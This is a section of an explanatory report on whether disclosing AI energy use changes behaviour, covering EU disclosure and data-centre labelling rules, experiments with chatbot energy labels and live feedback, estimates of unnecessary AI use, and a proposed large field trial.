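### Why the energy figure doesn't answer a social objection

A chip that used 90% less energy to generate an image would reduce the environmental harm from that image by about as much. Neither that chip nor a home computer running the model on solar power would resolve the complaint of an artist whose pictures the developer copied without permission. The artist objects to the lack of consent and payment, and the copying happened before anyone typed a request.

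One person interviewed by Mahinpei and colleagues named two separate things that could change some of their opinions: lower environmental consumption, and a fair way of getting consent and paying for training data. A developer could do one without the other. For example, a model trained entirely on licensed pictures might use more electricity than its rivals.

A single use can also greatly affect one person. A publisher who generates a book cover instead of commissioning it may use only about 1 Wh, but an illustrator loses the whole fee. Someone who generates a picture for a friend's birthday card may use the same energy without taking work from an illustrator.

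## Does disclosing energy use change what people do?

An energy label can change which AI model people choose in an experiment, but researchers have not yet shown that labels or energy figures reduce the electricity people use in everyday life. The trials so far were small or short, or measured only what people said they would do. Chatbot users rarely see this information, because the energy data that European law requires for AI models goes mainly to regulators.

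### What companies must disclose, and to whom

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models, including the LLMs behind the main chatbots, to keep technical documentation that covers each model's energy consumption, as White & Case's *Energy efficiency requirements under the EU AI Act* explains. They can estimate the figure if they don't know it exactly. The rule also applies to American companies that offer their models in the EU.

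This documentation is meant for regulators and for companies that build their own products on a model, according to the European Commission's *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali* (2025), a voluntary code of practice for developers. It isn't meant for the public, such as someone choosing between two chatbots.

| EU measure | Who gets the information | Status in early December 2026 |
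|---|---|---|
| Energy documentation for AI models | Mainly regulators | In force |
| Energy and water reporting by data centres | A European database, which publishes some data | In force |
| A-to-G label for data centres | The public | Commission approved it in September; first labels due in August 2027 |
| Energy and emissions label for AI | Not decided | Under study |

The rule for AI models has critics. In October 2025, Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, complained to the EU Ombudsman that the code of practice makes an exception for missing energy data. He argues that this contradicts the AI Act and makes the disclosure requirement unenforceable, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*. The Green Software Foundation objects that developers must document energy use but don't have to measure carbon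 emissions. The EU's AI Office has mostly relied on technical talks with companies and expects to use its formal powers when talks aren't enough, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

A label for AI itself is still only a possibility. The European Commission has ordered a study of how to measure AI's energy use and emissions, which will also help it design a potential label, according to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*.

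The rules for data centres are further along. Operators of sites with at least 500 kW of computing equipment already report to the European database, according to Arthur Cox's *Data centres EU consults on regulation for rating sustainability* (2026). The new label will turn some of those reports into grades. The European Parliament and the Council had two months to comment after the Commission approved the label, according to Telecompaper's *EU approves data centre energy labelling scheme*.

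Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026) describes the July draft, which gives each site one grade for its power usage effectiveness (PUE) and another for the water it takes in per kWh of computing. For energy, a site gets an A if its PUE is 1.15 or less and a G if it is above 1.9. For water, it gets an A if it takes in no more than 0.1 litres per kWh and a G if it takes in more than 1 litre. A data centre with Google's worldwide averages, a PUE of about 1.09 and 1.1 litres per kWh, would get an A for energy and probably a G for water, a trade-off that a single score would hide.

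But neither grade shows how much useful work a site does with its electricity. Uptime Intelligence's *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026) criticises an earlier draft for leaving out the efficiency of the computing equipment. A site could get an A for energy while its servers ran a much larger model than users needed. Linklaters expects the label to influence investors and public buyers, but it is less likely to influence people who use chatbots.

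ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026) reports that the Commission is also preparing minimum performance standards for data centres and plans to propose them in the second quarter of 2027. Unlike labels, these standards would not depend on anyone reading them.

### How many models come with environmental data

Developers became more open about environmental impact until 2022, and then less so. Luccioni and colleagues examined 754 notable AI models released between 2010 and March 2025. They counted a disclosure as direct if the developer reported energy use or emissions, and as indirect if outsiders could estimate these, for example because the developer had published the model or the amount of computation used to train it.

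No developer directly disclosed a model's energy use before 2019. The share of models with a direct disclosure peaked at 10% in 2022, then fell sharply as companies released more commercial models and kept the details secret. By early 2025, most new models again came with no usable information about their energy use.

Disclosure was also rare among the most popular models. Of the 20 that handled the most traffic on OpenRouter in May 2025, only Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which handled 2% of the tokens, had a direct disclosure. Two DeepSeek models and one from Mistral had indirect ones.

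Google, Mistral and OpenAI have since published environmental figures for a typical request. The Google and OpenAI figures each describe a whole service at one point in time, so they don't help a user choose between a company's small and large models.

### An energy label for chatbots

Klesel and Messer tested an energy label like the one on European fridges. They recruited British adults through Prolific and analysed the answers of 365. Each participant chose between two chatbots with the same invented name, one rated five stars out of five for performance and the other three. Of the participants, 192 saw only the star ratings, while a randomly chosen 173 also saw energy grades of F for the five-star chatbot and B for the three-star one.

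The share of participants who chose the efficient, three-star chatbot rose about eightfold, from 4.7% (9 of 192) without the grades to 39.3% (68 of 173) with them. The published odds ratio, which adjusts for environmental attitudes, is 12.89 (95% confidence interval 6.11 to 27.17), close to the unadjusted ratio of about 13. The odds ratio is larger than the eightfold rise because it compares odds, meaning the number who chose the chatbot divided by the number who did not, rather than shares of all participants.

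If a small model used a tenth as much energy per request as a large one, and everyone made the same number of requests, a shift of this size would cut total energy use by about a third. The real effect would probably be smaller. Participants who saw no grades had no reason to choose the three-star chatbot, because nothing suggested that it was faster or cheaper. Real small models are often both, so many people already choose them and a label would change fewer people's choices. The task also had low stakes, and the session took about ten minutes. Even under these conditions, 61% of the people who saw the grades chose the chatbot with an F.

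The label had more effect on people with stronger environmental attitudes. Among people who saw only the stars, those attitudes made no clear difference, presumably because they couldn't tell which chatbot used less energy.

Both chatbots secretly ran the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, so the researchers could see whether people would judge identical technology differently. Among those who saw the grades, people who chose the "efficient" chatbot were less satisfied than people who chose the other (median 5.33 versus 6.00) and rated their chatbot's quality slightly lower. Klesel and Messer call this a placebo effect, in which people perceived the answers as worse because they expected them to be.

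That is plausible, but the participants chose their own chatbot, so the two groups may have differed from the start. People willing to accept a weaker chatbot may be less enthusiastic about chatbots. The three stars may also have lowered expectations more than the energy grade did. Researchers would have to assign the stars and the grades at random to separate these explanations.

The experiment also tested for moral licensing, where people who have done something good feel free to be less careful later. People who chose the efficient chatbot sent a median of 4.5 prompts, compared with 4 for the others, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. But the researchers calculated that the test had only about a 5% chance of detecting a difference that small, so moral licensing could still happen, especially over weeks of use.

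### Live feedback during everyday use

Patkar and colleagues had 11 people from their own networks use a chatbot for ordinary tasks over five days. The chatbot had three modes (energy-efficient, balanced and performance), each running a different OpenAI model. It showed users an estimate of each prompt's energy use before and after they sent it, along with a running total. Participants sent 155 of their 278 prompts (55.8%) in the efficient mode and about a quarter in performance mode.

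The researchers estimated the energy with this formula:

energy (Wh) = a × input tokens + b × output tokens + 0.02

The values of a and b depend on the mode. For a 100-token prompt and a 500-token answer, the formula gives about 0.46 Wh in performance mode and 0.03 Wh in efficient mode.

By this method, the prompts used 165 Wh in total. They would have used 309 Wh if participants had sent them all in performance mode, so the researchers report a saving of 47%. But the trial had no control group and no period without feedback, so it can't show which modes people would have chosen without the energy information. If they would have used the balanced mode for every prompt, the total would have been about 42 Wh by the same formula, and their actual choices would have increased energy use almost fourfold. A fair test would give another group the same three modes without the energy information.

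In the trial, participants switched modes but didn't shorten their prompts. Performance mode accounted for about 89% of the energy used, and three heavy users accounted for 77%. Feedback that mainly affects short, easy requests could therefore leave most of the energy use unchanged.

Participants' average rating of their own energy awareness rose from 3.27 out of 5 on the first day to 4.44 on the last. The daily questions about energy may have caused some of that rise, and only 9 of the 11 participants answered on the last day. One participant found plain energy figures unhelpful and wanted "something that speaks a bit more to the heart".

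The trial of *GPTFootprint*, a browser extension, compared nine students' ChatGPT use during a week with the extension to their use in an earlier period. The extension converted their use into hours of light from a bulb and cups of water, gave them a score out of 100, and regularly interrupted them with a suggestion to take a break. The students said they had learned a lot, but together they sent 18.6% more queries than before.

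Four students sent fewer queries, four sent more and one sent the same number. One student's queries rose by 1,500%, which they put down to writing they had to do. With only nine people, a few deadlines can outweigh any effect of the feedback, so the results don't show that the extension backfired. One student found the information upsetting, but "Not upsetting enough to swear off ChatGPT altogether". The extension's figures were based on 2.9 Wh per query, about ten times the best recent estimates for a short answer, and even these exaggerated figures didn't clearly reduce use.

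### Messages and extra steps

Larger experiments have tested what people say they will do. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly assigned 2,142 US adults to read a positive text about AI's environmental impact, a negative one or none. The positive text explained how AI could save energy in buildings. The negative one compared AI's possible electricity use to that of whole countries. Each text cited either a scientist or the news media, and the choice of source made almost no difference.

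Participants answered on scales from −100 to 100. The negative text lowered their rating of AI's environmental impact by 29 points, and the positive one raised it by 21. The negative text also lowered their expected future use of chatbots, but only by about 9 points, while the positive text had no clear effect. The texts therefore changed what people believed about AI much more than how much they planned to use it. Participants answered straight after reading, and nobody checked what they did later.

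Reading the positive text made people about 8 points more willing to pay for a chatbot subscription, although the text was about buildings, not chatbots. This suggests that accurate disclosure could also encourage chatbot use. Someone who believes that a short answer uses 3 Wh may use chatbots more after learning that it takes about a tenth of that. If more people find the figures reassuring than worrying, disclosure could increase total use while leaving people better informed.

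Making an AI task slightly harder may encourage responsible use more than a message about AI's environmental effects. *Design tweaks promote responsible AI use for environmental protection, research shows* (Lundeberg, 2026) describes a study by Cheng Chen of Oregon State University and colleagues, who tested two ways to make people pause before generating an image. One was a message about AI's environmental effects. The other required people to search for existing images and describe in detail what they wanted. The extra steps strengthened people's intention to use AI responsibly, while the message increased their trust but did little to change their intentions.

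The extra steps could also save energy directly, because a user might find a suitable existing picture or need fewer attempts to generate one. But the university's account reports only what people intended to do and gives no sample size. The steps also take time, so a company that competes on convenience has little reason to add them.

### How much AI use is unnecessary?

Disclosure can save energy without making people worse off only if they now use more AI than their tasks need. Two studies have tried to estimate how often that happens. Their headline figures, 43% and 42%, are similar but measure different things.

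Jennings, Deb and de Souza Santos (2026), in *Sustainable AI Assistance Through Digital Sobriety*, classified 148 software-related requests from a public collection of chatbot conversations. They judged 64 (43.2%) unnecessary, because a web search or existing documentation could have given the answer. They found that 61 needed more complex reasoning and left 23 undecided. Most of the unnecessary requests were only for information, such as how a standard sorting method works.

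The method probably overstates the share. Before drawing their sample, the researchers kept only prompts with a sentence that began with a word such as "how", "what" or "explain". This favours factual questions over instructions to write or fix code. A coding agent's work today is also very different from these single questions.

Jennings and colleagues suggest that avoiding unnecessary requests could cut energy use by up to 43%. They assume every request uses the same amount of energy, although looking up a fact usually takes less than a long coding task. They also assume that a web search uses 0.03 Wh, a tenth of the 0.3 Wh they assume for an AI request. The search figure seems to come from Google's 2009 blog post, which gave 0.3 Wh. At that figure, replacing an AI request with a search would save no energy.

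The 42% comes from Zhang and Long, and most of it is conversations that they thought a small language model could handle. Only 6.4% needed no language model, far below the 43.2% in the software study. Zhang and Long call these classifications a first pass, and people haven't checked them yet. Together, the two studies suggest that using a smaller model is a more realistic way to save energy than avoiding AI altogether.

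### Labels, defaults, automatic choice and pricing

A label requires users to notice it, understand it and act on it, perhaps many times a day. If a small, efficient model is the default, users get it unless they ask for a larger one. Klesel and Messer suggest that designers set this default, and note that defaults are among the most effective ways to influence a choice.

The savings also depend on which model people use now. Zhang and Long calculate that matching each task to the least demanding suitable tool would use about 10% less energy than sending every request to a standard leading model, and about 76% less than sending every request to a reasoning model. A company's choice of default model could therefore affect energy use more than any information it gives users.

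With automatic choice, or routing, software sends each request to the smallest model predicted to handle it well. Users don't have to think about energy, and the company has a reason to use routing because small models are cheaper to run. But users lose some control and may not know which model answered. If the chosen model is too small for the task, they may have to ask again. Patkar and colleagues propose a compromise in which the chatbot recommends a mode and the user decides.

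Pricing could also discourage heavy use, but a charge for electricity alone would barely affect text chats. At 10 cents per kWh, the electricity for a short answer (0.34 Wh) costs about 0.003 cents, and the electricity for a typical coding-agent task (150 Wh) costs 1.5 cents. A charge for all computing costs would discourage use much more because it would also cover the chips. Many subscriptions charge a flat fee, so an extra request costs the user nothing. Charging for each request would put the most pressure on people with the least money, whether or not their use was wasteful.

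Brodeur and colleagues cite a review of more than 430 studies of other environmental behaviour, in which interventions typically changed behaviour by 2 to 12 percentage points. Financial incentives and comparisons with other people worked best, while education and feedback worked least well. The chatbot label's effect of almost 35 points is far above that range, which is another reason to expect a smaller effect in everyday use.

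### What a large trial would need to measure

Zhang and Long propose a field trial with four groups. One would use AI as normal, a second would see energy and cost labels, a third would also get a recommended model, and a fourth would start with the efficient model but could easily switch. Their draft also describes an experiment in which simple information shifts people's choices, but it gives no figures and refers to "expected" results, so it isn't yet evidence that such information changes behavior.

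The main outcome should be energy per successful task:

energy per successful task = (energy for first attempts + energy for repeated work) ÷ number of successful tasks

How often people choose a small model is not enough to work out how much energy they save, because they may turn to a large model when the small one fails. Suppose the large model uses 1 Wh per task and always succeeds, while the small one uses 0.1 Wh but fails one time in five. Trying the small model first then uses an average of 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.3 Wh, a saving of 70%. If the small model used 0.5 Wh and failed half the time, the average would be 1 Wh and there would be no saving.

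The trial would also need to record each person's total use, because people might send more requests if they felt each one was harmless. It should last for months, since people may stop noticing a label. It should also include coding agents and video generation, which use far more energy than short answers. Researchers could test whether a label makes good answers seem worse by showing it to only some users of the same model.

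Such a trial would have to be large because energy use varies so much between people. If the standard deviation were twice the average, a common rule of thumb gives the number of people needed in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5% reduction:

16 × (2 ÷ 0.05)² = 25,600

A trial of that size is far beyond most university budgets, but it would need only a tiny share of a major chatbot's users. The company that runs the chatbot also has the energy records, so independent researchers would need its cooperation to carry out the trial and check the results.
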